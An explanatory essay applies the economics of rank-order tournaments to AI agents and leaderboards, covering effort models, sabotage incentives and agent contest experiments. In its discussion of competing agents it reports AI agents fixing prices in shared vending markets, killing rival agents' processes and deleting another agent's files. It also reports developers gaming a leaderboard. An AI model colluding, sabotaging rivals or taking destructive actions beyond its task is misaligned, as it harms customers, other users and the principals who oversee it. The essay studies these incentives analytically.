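# Rank-order tournaments among AI agents and the incentives they create

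## What is a rank-order tournament, and where do AI agents enter one?

A rank-order tournament is a competition whose prizes depend only on the order in which the contestants finish. In a tennis match, for example, the organiser, meaning whoever sets the ranking rule and the prizes, fixes the winner's and loser's prizes before play starts, and the margin of victory doesn't change either. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) used the idea to explain pay inside firms. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills are the same as the day before. Lazear and Rosen treat the president's salary as a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work for the job.

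Rank-based rewards now also apply in settings that involve AI. Developers compete for rank on public leaderboards of AI models, web publishers for rank in search results, advertisers for ad slots, and sellers for purchases made by software that shops for people. Economists have found that rank-based rewards can make people work harder, but can also make it profitable to gamble, harm a rival or collude with one. Whether AI agents and the firms behind them respond the same way is a newer question, and many of the experiments cited on it involve some other kind of conflict.

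### The same scores, paid two ways

A piece rate, unlike a rank-order tournament, pays each contestant for its own output. Suppose three coding agents each attempt 100 tasks, and the organiser has $2,390 to hand out.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Pay at $10 a task | Pay by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $900 | $1,600 |
| B | 89 | $890 | $600 |
| C | 60 | $600 | $190 |

A solved one more task than B. That task is worth $10 at the piece rate and $1,000 under the prizes, which is the prize spread between first and second place. If B solved two more tasks, it would earn $20 more at the piece rate and $1,000 more under the prizes. If C solved 25 more, it would earn an extra $250 at the piece rate but nothing extra under the prizes, because it would still be third.

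If the whole test were harder and every agent solved ten fewer tasks, each would lose $100 at the piece rate. The prizes would not change, because a common shock (luck or difficulty that affects all contestants alike) leaves the order unchanged. If instead only B's server crashed and B solved 50 tasks, C would move up to second and collect a prize of $600 instead of $190, without having done any better work. C would have a reason to crash B's server. Economists call this sabotage, an act that uses effort or resources to lower a rival's output or standing without improving one's own output.

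A prize for rank is one kind of relative reward, meaning any reward that rises when a rival does worse. Rewarding each agent for its margin over the average would also be relative, but it would not be a tournament, because the reward would depend on the size of the margin.

Lazear and Rosen argue that an organiser might choose prizes because it may be easier to see who is ahead than to measure how much each contestant produced. They show that well-chosen prizes can induce the same investment as the best piece rate, at least among contestants who do not mind risk. The argument carries over easily to AI, where a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to score either. But it assumes that contestants commit to their effort in advance and do not communicate or collude, and AI agents in a shared market may well do both.

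### Agents and games

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an AI agent and finds autonomy in all of them. It defines agents as systems that carry out complex, goal-directed action across several domains with limited outside control. Most current agents combine a language model with memory and tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a language model can describe a strategy, while an agent can place the trades. An agent normally acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, who usually collects the prize. The contestant in a tournament may be a deployed agent, a model still in training, or the firm behind either.

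Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) describes web search as a game in which publishers are the players, the documents they write are their actions, and the search engine's ranking function mediates between them. A strategy specifies an action for every situation the player might face. One strategy is to copy whatever ranked highest last time. Students in the earliest controlled contests did this, according to *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for ranking competitions.

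A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It can leave every player worse off than another set of strategies would. Suppose two equally able contestants both work hard for a fixed prize, and each wins half the time. If both worked half as hard, each would still win half the time with less effort. But either could then gain by working a little harder than the other, so both working half as hard is not an equilibrium.

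The prize money in a tournament is nearly zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the others lose, because the purse is fixed. The tournament as a whole is not zero-sum, though people often describe it that way, because effort is a burden to the contestants. The two contestants above would both be better off if they eased off together. That shared interest makes collusion tempting, meaning coordination among contestants for their own gain at the expense of the organiser, customers or other contestants. Such deals are easier to keep in a repeated game, where the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before, for example by retaliating against a rival who broke a promise.

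### Four places where rank pays

The best-known leaderboard for AI models is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes, more than 82 million by Arena's count, into scores. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), Arena also sells detailed performance analysis to the laboratories whose models it ranks, a business with annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026. A high place brings a developer users, publicity, funding and eventually revenue, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Yet the differences in quality between places can be tiny. For the week ending 6 September 2026, a Chinese digest of the rankings, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), gave the top three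 models 1507, 1505 and 1504 points, with a margin of error of about five points on the leader. The model in 20th place had 1482, and on the usual Elo scale a 25-point gap means that the leader would win about 54% of votes between the two. The rewards depend almost entirely on rank, but not completely, because buyers can also see the scores and prices, and there is more than one first place to win. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) models developers as valuing first place on several boards at once, such as the one for models with openly released weights or the one for cheap models. If there were only one first place to win, it would be hard to explain why developers enter models that are plainly weaker than their own best.

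In web search the contestants are publishers, and a growing number of them use language models to write or revise their pages. The search engine ranks the pages by how well it estimates they suit the query. An antitrust case against Google produced unusually good evidence of what a high rank is worth. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) put the top result's share of clicks at about 35%, and the share of the first result on page two at about 1%. Better pages tend to rank higher, so those shares alone would not show that rank causes clicks, but the Commission also had evidence that moving the first result down to third cut its clicks by about half. The prize has since shrunk. Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* reported that some 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without any click. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*,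 from Ahrefs, which sells search-optimisation tools, estimates that Google's AI-written summaries reduce the click rate by 58% for the first result and 19% for the tenth. If that is right, the summaries roughly halve the ratio between first-place and tenth-place clicks. Rank does not fully determine the reward, because publishers earn from visitors, whose number and spending vary, and because order is only part of visibility. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes a July 2026 decision on Google in which the Commission also counted pictures, frequency of display and the amount of information shown as part of ranking.

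In a position auction, bids help determine the order of several slots, such as the ads beside a page of search results. The order seldom depends on bids alone. PPC Land reports that in the block of product ads the Commission examined, only comparison-shopping services may bid, on behalf of merchants; their ads must meet relevance and quality thresholds before entering the auction; and the bidder pays for each click. Because of that payment, the top slot may not be the most profitable. Suppose a click is worth $3 to an advertiser, the top slot brings 100 clicks at $2 each, and the second slot brings 60 clicks at $1 each. The advertiser would earn $100 from the top slot and $120 from the second, so a bidding agent that simply tried to come first would earn its principal $20 less.

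In an agent marketplace, software chooses the seller. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) imagines linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. The contestants are sellers or their agents, and the measure is whatever sways the buyer's agent. That can include position in a list. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, notes that search order becomes critical when agents favour the first proposal they receive. But the value of a position can depend on the buyer's instructions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated how much various features of a listing swayed an AI shopper. In the default runs, a spot in the top row helped, and an "Overall Pick" badge helped several times as much. When the researchers told the shopper to ignore position and put price first, the top row became a slight handicap. Sellers in such markets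 earn price minus cost, so this is mostly ordinary competition for profit, with a contest for position inside it. Some designs have no list. In the markets that *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses, agents bid for the right to answer each prompt and receive a reward that depends on the quality of the answer.

### How a prize reaches an agent's behaviour

A prize that a company can win affects its AI agent only if something connects the two, most plainly the agent's instructions. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), Ma, Ma and colleagues told debating agents that the loser would receive no benefits and "will be removed from the platform". Instructions can also set a goal about money without mentioning rank. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, with instructions to generate profits by stocking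 popular products and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Instructions can also differ from the organiser's real scoring. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), where language models set questions for one another, the researchers told the models they would earn a point for creating a valid question and a point for each correct answer, but ranked them by a separate method.

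Agents can also be ranked earlier, during training or selection. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts a model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *ArenaRL* (2026) bases the reward on how a response places in a knockout within a group, instead of scoring each response separately, and applies the method to open-ended work such as travel planning. *RLRF* (2025) trains document-writing agents on data from simulated ranking competitions between language models. An agent trained or selected this way may try to win without being told to. But what it learns will depend on what the rivals could do to each other. If a model writes each travel plan in isolation, no plan can damage another, so a knockout among them would reward better plans without giving the model practice in sabotage.

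Developers can also pursue a higher rank without the model knowing about it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined how Chatbot Arena let providers test several private variants of a model and withhold results. Hays and colleagues study a related tactic, in which a developer enters identical copies of one model so that each has a separate chance of getting a lucky score from the votes. The model answers questions exactly as before. This kind of evidence is about companies, and it would be a mistake to infer from it that the model has a competitive disposition.

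Even an agent told directly to win may not pursue the prize its operator wants. It may respond only to its own score, or it may show spite, a willingness to give up some of its own payoff to lower a rival's. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes one test of this, in which a model picks one of four options from a table of payoffs. The researchers then tell it that it leads or trails another model, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they reveal the other model's supposed choice and let it change again. If the model changes its choice when told its standing, even though the payoffs stay the same, it is responding to rank.

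### Telling a tournament from other conflicts

In an experiment with competing agents, an agent's payoff may depend on its rank, its own profit in a shared market, or its success at a task that others are undoing. A rough check is to hold the agent's achievements fixed and consider whether its payoff would change if a rival failed.

When rank decides the payoff, an agent can gain simply because a rival fails, as in the debate that Ma and colleagues staged. In a shared market, a rival's failure helps only if its customers move to the agent. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it ends up with. A variant puts several agents' machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude formed a price-fixing cartel there, and in a later run, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals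 in simulated vending competition* (2026), three models from different developers also began to coordinate prices. Higher prices across the market raise every agent's balance and leave the ranking much as it was, which suggests that the agents were trying to make money rather than only to finish ahead. Lopsided results do not make a market a tournament. In *Market-Bench* (2026), only a few of 20 AI retailers consistently grew their capital, but each one's result was still its own profit and loss.

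AI agents can come into conflict over a task without a prize or a market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) recounts one of these experiments, in which several agents shared a computer system and each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. Nobody told them at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that the others were interfering on purpose and were killing each other's processes. *ClashBench* (2026) produces a similar conflict by giving an agent a job that needs a resource already in use. In the default condition, agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and frequently went ahead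 anyway; one deleted the incumbent's files and installed its own. These agents needed a rival out of the way, and would not have gained if it had merely done badly at some other job. A smaller prize spread would not have reduced the conflict, because there was no prize.

An experiment can also be a tournament for an agent's developer but not for the agent. A vending agent runs a business for profit, but the benchmark's public leaderboard ranks models by the balance they earn, and a developer may gain from its model's rank.

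## How much effort does a prize for rank buy?

When rank determines the payoff, extra effort raises a contestant's payoff only if it changes their rank. Lazear and Rosen derived a formula for effort from that fact, and much of the later work on tournaments starts from it.

### The two-contestant model

Two equally able contestants each choose an amount of effort, e, without seeing the other's choice. A contestant's output is its effort plus noise, which is random luck that averages zero. The contestant with the higher output wins the prize W₁, and the other gets W₂. Effort costs C(e), and each further unit costs more than the last.

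The first contestant wins if its lead in effort is larger than its rival's lead in luck. Call the rival's luck minus its own the noise difference, and let G(x) be the probability that this difference is below x. The first contestant's expected payoff is then

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × G(e₁ − e₂) − C(e₁)

It gets the lower prize for certain, adds the prize spread with probability G, and pays for its effort either way. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by about g(e₁ − e₂), where g is the density of the noise difference, a measure of how likely that difference is to fall near a given point. The contestant gains by adding effort until its marginal cost C′, the cost of one more unit, equals the value of the extra chance:

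C′(e₁) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(e₁ − e₂)

The rival faces the same condition, so in equilibrium the two choose the same effort and the gap between them is zero:

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The term g(0) is large when the two often finish so close together that a little more output would swap them.

Suppose the prizes are 100 and 0, effort e costs e²/2, and each contestant's luck is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between the two contestants' luck has a standard deviation of about 14.1, and its density at zero is 0.0282. One more unit of effort therefore raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, which is worth 2.82. The marginal cost of effort is e, so each contestant stops at an effort of 2.82.

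A piece rate of 2.82 per unit of output would produce the same effort. Prizes of 1,100 and 1,000 would too, because only the gap between them affects effort. The level of the prizes affects who enters. Each contestant in the example expects to win 50 and spends about 4 on effort, so it would pay up to 46 to enter.

More luck means less effort. If the standard deviation of each contestant's noise were 20 instead of 10, effort would halve to 1.41, and the organiser would have to double the spread to restore it. But the formula fails when there is too little luck. With a standard deviation of 2.5, it gives an effort of about 11.3, which costs 64, more than the 50 that each contestant expects to win. Either one would do better by making no effort, so there is no equilibrium in which both choose a fixed effort. Lazear and Rosen conclude that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant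 factor."

### Unequal contestants

Now suppose one contestant produces 20 more units of output than its rival for the same effort. The outcome is close only when the weaker contestant's luck is better by about 20. The probability density of that difference in luck is 0.0104, so both contestants cut their effort to about 1.04. The stronger one wins about 92% of the time.

The favourite reduces its effort exactly as much as the underdog does, because a unit of effort from either one shifts the gap between them by the same amount and so changes the result equally often. Economists call this effect discouragement, though for the favourite it is closer to complacency. Lazear and Rosen show that a suitable handicap can restore efficient effort if the organiser knows the contestants' abilities in advance.

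The best-known evidence comes from golf. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods between 1999 and 2006. Strong players took almost one stroke more on average when Woods played. Weaker players' scores, by contrast, changed little or not at all, and these players had little chance of winning. The effect did not appear during Woods's slump in 2003 and 2004, which suggests that his form mattered and not just the larger crowds. But Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman re-examined the evidence in 2014 and argued that problems in Brown's statistical design had produced the result. Results from other studies are mixed. Ryuichi Tanaka and Kazutoshi Ishino (2012) found a smaller effect, about 0.3 strokes, for a Japanese golf star, while Brian Hill (2014) found that sprinters ran faster against Usain Bolt.

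Even if Brown was right, golf differs from the two-contestant model. A dominant player takes only one prize from a large field, and the others can still compete for second place. The discouragement the model predicts should be stronger with few contestants or when first place is worth far more than second. The model also assumes that contestants know about the gap in ability, so an AI agent that doesn't know how good its rivals are has no reason to be discouraged by them.

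### Shared luck

A ranking needs only an ordering of the contestants, and it cancels out shocks that affect them all equally. But it also exposes each contestant to its rivals' individual luck. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) describes a tournament as judging contestants against a random standard, and works out when an organiser should accept that randomness.

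The contestants in their model dislike risk and must be paid more to bear it. They show that the best individual contracts beat the best tournament when there is no common shock. If the common shock varies enough, the tournament does better. It also does better if there are enough contestants, because rank in a large field is a very accurate measure of how well a contestant did apart from the shock. The organiser doesn't need to know how large such shocks tend to be, because the best tournament is the same whatever their distribution.

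In *Prizes and Incentives* (1983), Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz studied a shock that multiplies output instead of adding to it. Such a shock also changes how much an extra unit of effort produces, which makes their results hard to compare with those for additive shocks.

Copies of one AI model tend to find the same tasks hard, so they are likely to share a good deal of luck. If the correlation between the two contestants' noise in the running example is 0.75, three quarters of the variance in the noise difference cancels. The standard deviation of that difference falls from 14.1 to 7.1, its density at zero doubles, and effort doubles to about 5.64. The cost of effort quadruples, from about 4 to about 16 for each contestant. The organiser gets twice the effort for the same prize money, while the contestants are worse off because they work harder and still win only half the time.

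Suppose the organiser instead pays 100 to any contestant whose output beats a fixed mark, set at the output the organiser expects. Effort is then 3.99, whatever the correlation between contestants' noise. This is more than the 2.82 from a prize for rank with independent noise, but less than the 5.64 with correlated noise. In this example, the two schemes produce equal effort at a correlation of 0.5.

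Shared luck raises effort only if the contestants are well matched. With a correlation of 0.75 and an ability gap of 20, effort drops to about 0.10, because luck almost never closes the gap. A large and a small model from the same family might be matched this unevenly. Even between equals, when the correlation is above about 0.92, the formula again gives more effort than a contestant's expected winnings justify.

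### Contests in which everyone pays

Economists often use two other models of contests. A Tullock contest works like a raffle, so a contestant who supplies 60% of the total effort has a 60% chance of winning the prize. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins, and the losers pay their bids too. A rank-order tournament is roughly an all-pay auction when luck doesn't affect the ranking.

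The all-pay auction has no equilibrium in fixed bids when contestants know how much the prize is worth to one another. If one of two rivals always bid 50 for a prize of 100, the other could bid 51 and gain 49. Each must therefore choose its bid at random. With two equal contestants, every bid between 0 and 100 should be equally likely.

The table applies each model to the same case: two contestants, a prize of 100 and an effort cost of e²/2.

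| Contest | Effort by each contestant | Combined effort cost, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, independent noise | 2.82 | 8% |
| Tournament, ability gap of 20 | 1.04 | 1% |
| Tournament, noise correlated at 0.75 | 5.64 | 32% |
| Tullock contest | 5.00 | 25% |
| All-pay auction | 9.43 on average | 100% |

In the all-pay auction, the contestants together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. *Search Contests* (2026) credits the general result for equal contestants to a 1996 paper by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries. For the Tullock contest, *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the share of the prize's value spent on effort as (1/γ) × (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of contestants and γ measures how steeply the cost of effort rises. If each unit of effort costs the same, γ is 1, so two contestants together spend half the prize's value and many contestants spend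 nearly all of it. With the quadratic cost in the table, γ is 2, and the share stays below half however many contestants there are.

Whether this effort is wasted depends on what the organiser does with the losers' output. If three agents each write a program and the customer keeps one, most of the work on the other two is lost. But shoppers may benefit from all three sellers' work when each improves a product to move up a list.

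### One large prize or several smaller ones

An organiser with a fixed purse must also decide how to divide it. Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela studied this in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), using all-pay contests in which each contestant knows its own ability but not its rivals'. They found that a single prize produces the most total effort if each further unit of effort is no harder to supply than the one before. If further units are harder to supply, several prizes may be better.

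Dawei Fang, Thomas Noe and Philipp Strack reached a stronger result in *Turning Up the Heat* (2020), for equally able contestants whose marginal costs rise. Making the prizes more unequal lowers effort, and so does adding contestants. A small calculation shows why. Take an all-pay auction with three contestants, a purse of 100 and the same quadratic cost. With a single prize of 100, average effort is 7.07 each. With two prizes of 50, so that only the last contestant gets nothing, it is 7.85. The contestants spend 100 in total either way, but the single prize produces a mixture of very high and very low efforts, and the very high ones are expensive for what they add. (Adding a contestant can still raise total effort, even as each one does less.)

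*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) finds that in large fields, giving prizes strictly to the best performers raises the standard needed to win until some contestants stay out. When each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, the effort lost from those who stay out can outweigh the extra effort from those who compete. A lottery can then do better than a strict ranking. More precise measurement of effort strengthens the case for a lottery, contrary to the common intuition that a more accurate leaderboard must give better incentives.

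These results depend on how quickly marginal costs rise, and for AI agents they probably rise fast. An agent's effort consists largely of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The thousandth token costs about as much as the first but usually improves the answer less, so each further improvement costs more than the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) aims to measure these diminishing returns by tracking how the Elo ratings of agent systems change as the systems use more tokens on fourteen open-ended problems, with a target budget of 100 million tokens per task.

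### Computing power as effort

AI agents don't get tired, but they use computing power, which costs money, and the theory works with any kind of cost. The more serious difficulty is that the agent usually doesn't pay this cost. In Lazear and Rosen's model, the contestant who chooses the effort also bears its cost. An agent's principal pays for its tokens, so unless the agent's instructions or training give it a reason to save them, it has no marginal cost to weigh against the prize. A larger prize might then have no effect on the agent. It might instead lead the principal to set a larger budget, in which case the formula describes the principal's behavior.

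Token use in competitions varies a lot. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) reports on a competition in which AI agents developed programs to play games against one another. The organisers limited the number of matches but not the tokens. Kimi K3 used 1.5 million tokens on one game and 89 million on another. GPT6-sol used 260 million tokens and won four gold medals, while Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million and won three. The models differed in ability, so these results don't show that tokens are useless, and token counts can't be used to compare effort across models.

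Agents may also be poor at deciding where to put their effort. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models a set of problems with one shared budget of actions, told them to maximise the total score, and reports that they struggle to allocate the budget rationally. An agent that cannot tell when further work on a problem is no longer worthwhile won't choose the level of effort where marginal cost equals marginal benefit, even if it is trying to.

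Differences in the price of computing power can also discourage contestants from competing, even without fatigue or loss of morale. Suppose two equal contestants are in a Tullock contest with a constant cost per unit of effort. A third contestant whose unit cost is at least twice theirs does best by spending nothing.

Lazear and Rosen's model also fits poorly on timing, because its contestants commit their effort before they know who their opponent is, while an agent can often watch a live ranking and buy more computing power when it falls behind. Neither side can recover what it has already spent, which can trap both into spending more. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) describes this trap in an all-pay auction with open bidding for a prize of 100 points. A player who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by stopping, but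 only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, and the rival then faces the same choice.

### Language models in contests

There is little direct evidence about language models. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (May 2026) found no published study that compared them with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. A few experiments come close to such a comparison.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent's share equalled its share of the total bids, which gives the same expected payoff as a Tullock contest. When prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff, the agents converged to the Nash equilibrium. With two agents and a resource worth 2, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium, so together they spend half the resource's value. People usually spend much more. In Roman Sheremeta's 2013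 review of 30 contest experiments, spending in the median experiment was 72% above equilibrium.

Yao and colleagues then told the agents in a prompt that lower bids would help everyone and suggested signalling with a low bid. In one run the agents' bids fell to 0.1 and 0.2, which reduced their combined spending from 50% to 15% of the value. Because the prompt had largely given them the strategy, the result is little evidence of whether agents would discover it themselves.

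*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the main source on all-pay auctions. It reports five experiments of 15 rounds, each with three GPT-4 bidders who knew only their own value for the prize, drawn at random between $0 and $99. This version of the auction does have an equilibrium in fixed bids, in which a bidder with value v bids 2v³/(3 × 99²). That is about $8.50 for a bidder who values the prize at $50 and about $50 for one who values it at $90.

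The models bid below their value 94.67% of the time and above it 0.89% of the time (two bids out of 225). Bidding below value is weak evidence of caution, because a bid of $40 on a value of $50 would also count and is nearly five times the equilibrium bid. A comparison with the first-price auction is more informative, because losers there pay nothing and the same bidder should bid about $33. The models' behaviour did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.26). They may not have adjusted enough to having to pay when they lost, though with so few bids the test could easily have missed a difference. Human bidders in all-pay auctions typically bid more than the equilibrium amount.

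Newer models may do better. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it bids, was almost exactly at equilibrium in the other private-value auctions for which Shah and colleagues had usable data. Teo's reason for expecting this is that models have been trained on the textbook solutions to standard games, so they can reproduce them without the mental limits that cause people to make mistakes.

But that argument fits poorly with evidence from games where the textbook solution is to randomise, as it is in an all-pay auction with known values. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models on a version of matching pennies, a well-known game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. Foster raised one player's reward for matching on a particular option. In equilibrium that player should still choose the option half the time,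 because choosing it more often would make the player predictable. At the highest reward, the models chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Human subjects made the same mistake in an earlier experiment with the same relative payoffs, where 96% chose that option.

Foster also told the models to choose one option with a stated probability, and none did so reliably without a tool for generating random numbers. With the tool they came much closer, but most remained exploitable in the game because randomizing accurately doesn't help an agent that has chosen the wrong probabilities. In an all-pay auction, a predictable bidder would pay its bid every round while an observant rival bid slightly more and won the prize.

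In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in language models' strategies for Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. This game too has no equilibrium in fixed choices. Strategies from more than 200 people outperformed those from several popular language models.

In Ferraz and Houf's auction experiment, 1,395 participants each played 30 rounds against a person or an agent. The agents, which raised their bids in real time, were neural networks trained on human play, not language models. The median pair's average closing price was 50, half the prize, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize. Facing an agent lowered the median price by 9.3% of the prize's value. Yet both sides finished with positive earnings in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human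 pairs. Some human pairs settled into taking turns winning at low prices. The agents seldom did, probably because only 28 of the 206 human pairs they had learned from ended with both players ahead.

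## When does it pay to harm rivals, gamble or enter copies?

In the two-contestant model so far, a contestant could improve its chance of winning only by working harder. In many real contests it could also lower its rival's output, take bigger risks with its own, or enter several times. Each of these tactics can help it win the prize without giving the organiser better work.

### Sabotage in the two-contestant model

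*Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argued that when workers are rewarded by comparison with one another, narrower pay gaps reduce uncooperative behaviour that hurts the firm. Adding sabotage to the running example shows why. The prizes are still 100 and 0, effort costs e²/2, and each contestant's luck has a standard deviation of 10. Each contestant now also chooses an amount of sabotage, s, which lowers the rival's output by s and costs the saboteur s².

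Taking one unit off the rival's output changes the gap between the two as much as adding one unit to one's own, so it raises the chance of winning by the same 2.8 percentage points, worth 2.82. A contestant adds sabotage until its marginal cost, 2s, reaches 2.82, at s = 1.41. Effort stays at 2.82, but the rival's sabotage destroys half of the output it adds. The two amounts of sabotage cancel out, so each contestant still wins half the time, after spending about 2 on sabotage as well as 4 on effort.

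Doubling the prize spread doubles both effort and sabotage, to 5.64 and 2.82 units. The organiser still gets more output, but only because sabotage costs more than effort in this example. If sabotage cost s²/2, the same as effort, each contestant would destroy exactly as much as the other produced, whatever the spread. If it cost less, a larger spread would lower output.

Other changes that make a contest closer also encourage sabotage. An ability gap of 20 cuts sabotage from 1.41 to 0.52 and reduces effort too, so a handicap that closes the gap restores both. A correlation of 0.75 between the contestants' luck doubles both sabotage and effort. Copies of one AI model probably share much of their luck, so they would gain more from sabotaging one another than equally able but unrelated agents would.

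### More rivals and stronger rivals

*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is more worthwhile when there are few contestants. Extra effort helps a contestant against every rival, whereas sabotaging one rival helps only against that rival and also benefits all the other contestants, without any effort on their part.

Suppose a third equal contestant joins the running example and only the winner gets a prize. Effort happens to stay at 2.82, but a unit of sabotage against one rival is now worth half as much as a unit of effort. If the cost depends on a contestant's total sabotage, each contestant does 0.71 units in total instead of 1.41. With 11 contestants, a unit of sabotage is worth a tenth as much as a unit of effort.

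Having more rivals doesn't dilute the gain from sabotage if one act harms them all. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), describes an experiment in which sabotage lowered all opponents' output at once, and the number of contestants made no difference. Software may offer many chances to do this. Corrupting a data source that all the other agents rely on takes the same effort whether there are two of them or twenty.

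With three or more contestants, a saboteur must also choose a target. If C expects A to beat B, damaging B gains C nothing, because C would still finish behind A, so C should target A. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that most theories and experiments agree that the ablest contestants attract the most sabotage. Very able people may then stay out of the contest, and others may hold back early on to avoid becoming a target. Both effects occur in theoretical models, and the second has also been found in laboratory contests with three people and several rounds. Subjects sabotaged whoever led going into the final round more heavily, and the prospect of this reduced effort in the early rounds.

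The prize structure can change which rival is worth attacking. If everyone except the last contestant wins, it makes more sense to attack the weakest rival, so that somebody else finishes last.

### Sabotage among students and athletes

Much of the evidence comes from laboratories because saboteurs usually hide what they do. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of four for 30 rounds. One member of each group acted as employer and chose a total wage bill and a prize spread, which could be zero. The other three then chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage. Each unit of sabotage lowered each rival's output by one. Luck raised or lowered each worker's output by up to 60 units, and the worker with the highest output won the larger prize.

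Effort and sabotage both rose with the spread, though less steeply than the theory predicts. Compared with fixed pay, the largest spread raised effort by about 21 units and sabotage by about 8. Because each worker had two rivals, the added sabotage removed about 16 of the 21 extra units, and each worker's output rose by only about 5.

The researchers then varied the setting. The baseline instructions used neutral language, and workers chose two numbers, A and B. A second version described employers and employees and called the destructive choice "sabotage". A third kept the neutral language but let all four members exchange text messages.

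| Version | Average effort | Average sabotage | Sabotage under fixed pay | Sabotage with a prize spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral language | 34.3 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Called "sabotage" | 35.0 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Messages allowed | 43.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 8.2 |

Calling the act sabotage had its clearest effect under fixed pay, where sabotage cost money and could not win anything. Where there was a prize, the drop from 11.0 to 9.9 was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that a plain label discourages pointless harm more than profitable harm. But the label came with the rest of the employment story, so the word alone may not explain the whole difference.

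Messages worked partly by changing the contract. Groups agreed on high fixed wages in return for high output, and employers chose fixed pay in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% in the baseline. Sabotage also fell in the rounds that still had a prize spread. But the benefit had disappeared by the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. The employer could read every message, so workers had no private channel for colluding against the employer.

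The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from sport. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that when Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. In judo, a 2009 rule change let competitors commit one forbidden defensive act without a penalty, and the number of such acts rose. Lower-ranked competitors committed more of them, and higher-ranked competitors faced more of them. In British horse racing, handicaps made the best horse less likely to win but increased interference between horses, as the two-contestant model predicts.

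These measures are imperfect because stopping the other team from scoring is sabotage by the economists' definition but also an accepted part of football. Evidence from workplaces is much thinner. In one survey, Australian employees helped one another less when their pay depended on relative performance. The only evidence from Microsoft here is an anecdote from an engineer, who reported that colleagues would "openly sabotage other people's efforts" when the company ranked its staff against one another.

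### Harm that costs nothing

Contestants do less sabotage when it also sets them back. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld considers what happens when it doesn't, using a tournament of computer programs that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs choose whether to cooperate or defect. Under the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Every program plays every other one, and the organiser ranks them by total points. Oesterheld then imagines that a program can occasionally make its opponent lose 100 points, with no loss to itself and without detection.

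When the reward depends on rank, a program's author always has a reason to take this chance, because an opponent's loss can't lower the program's own place and might raise it. The author would have no reason to take it if the organiser rewarded points instead.

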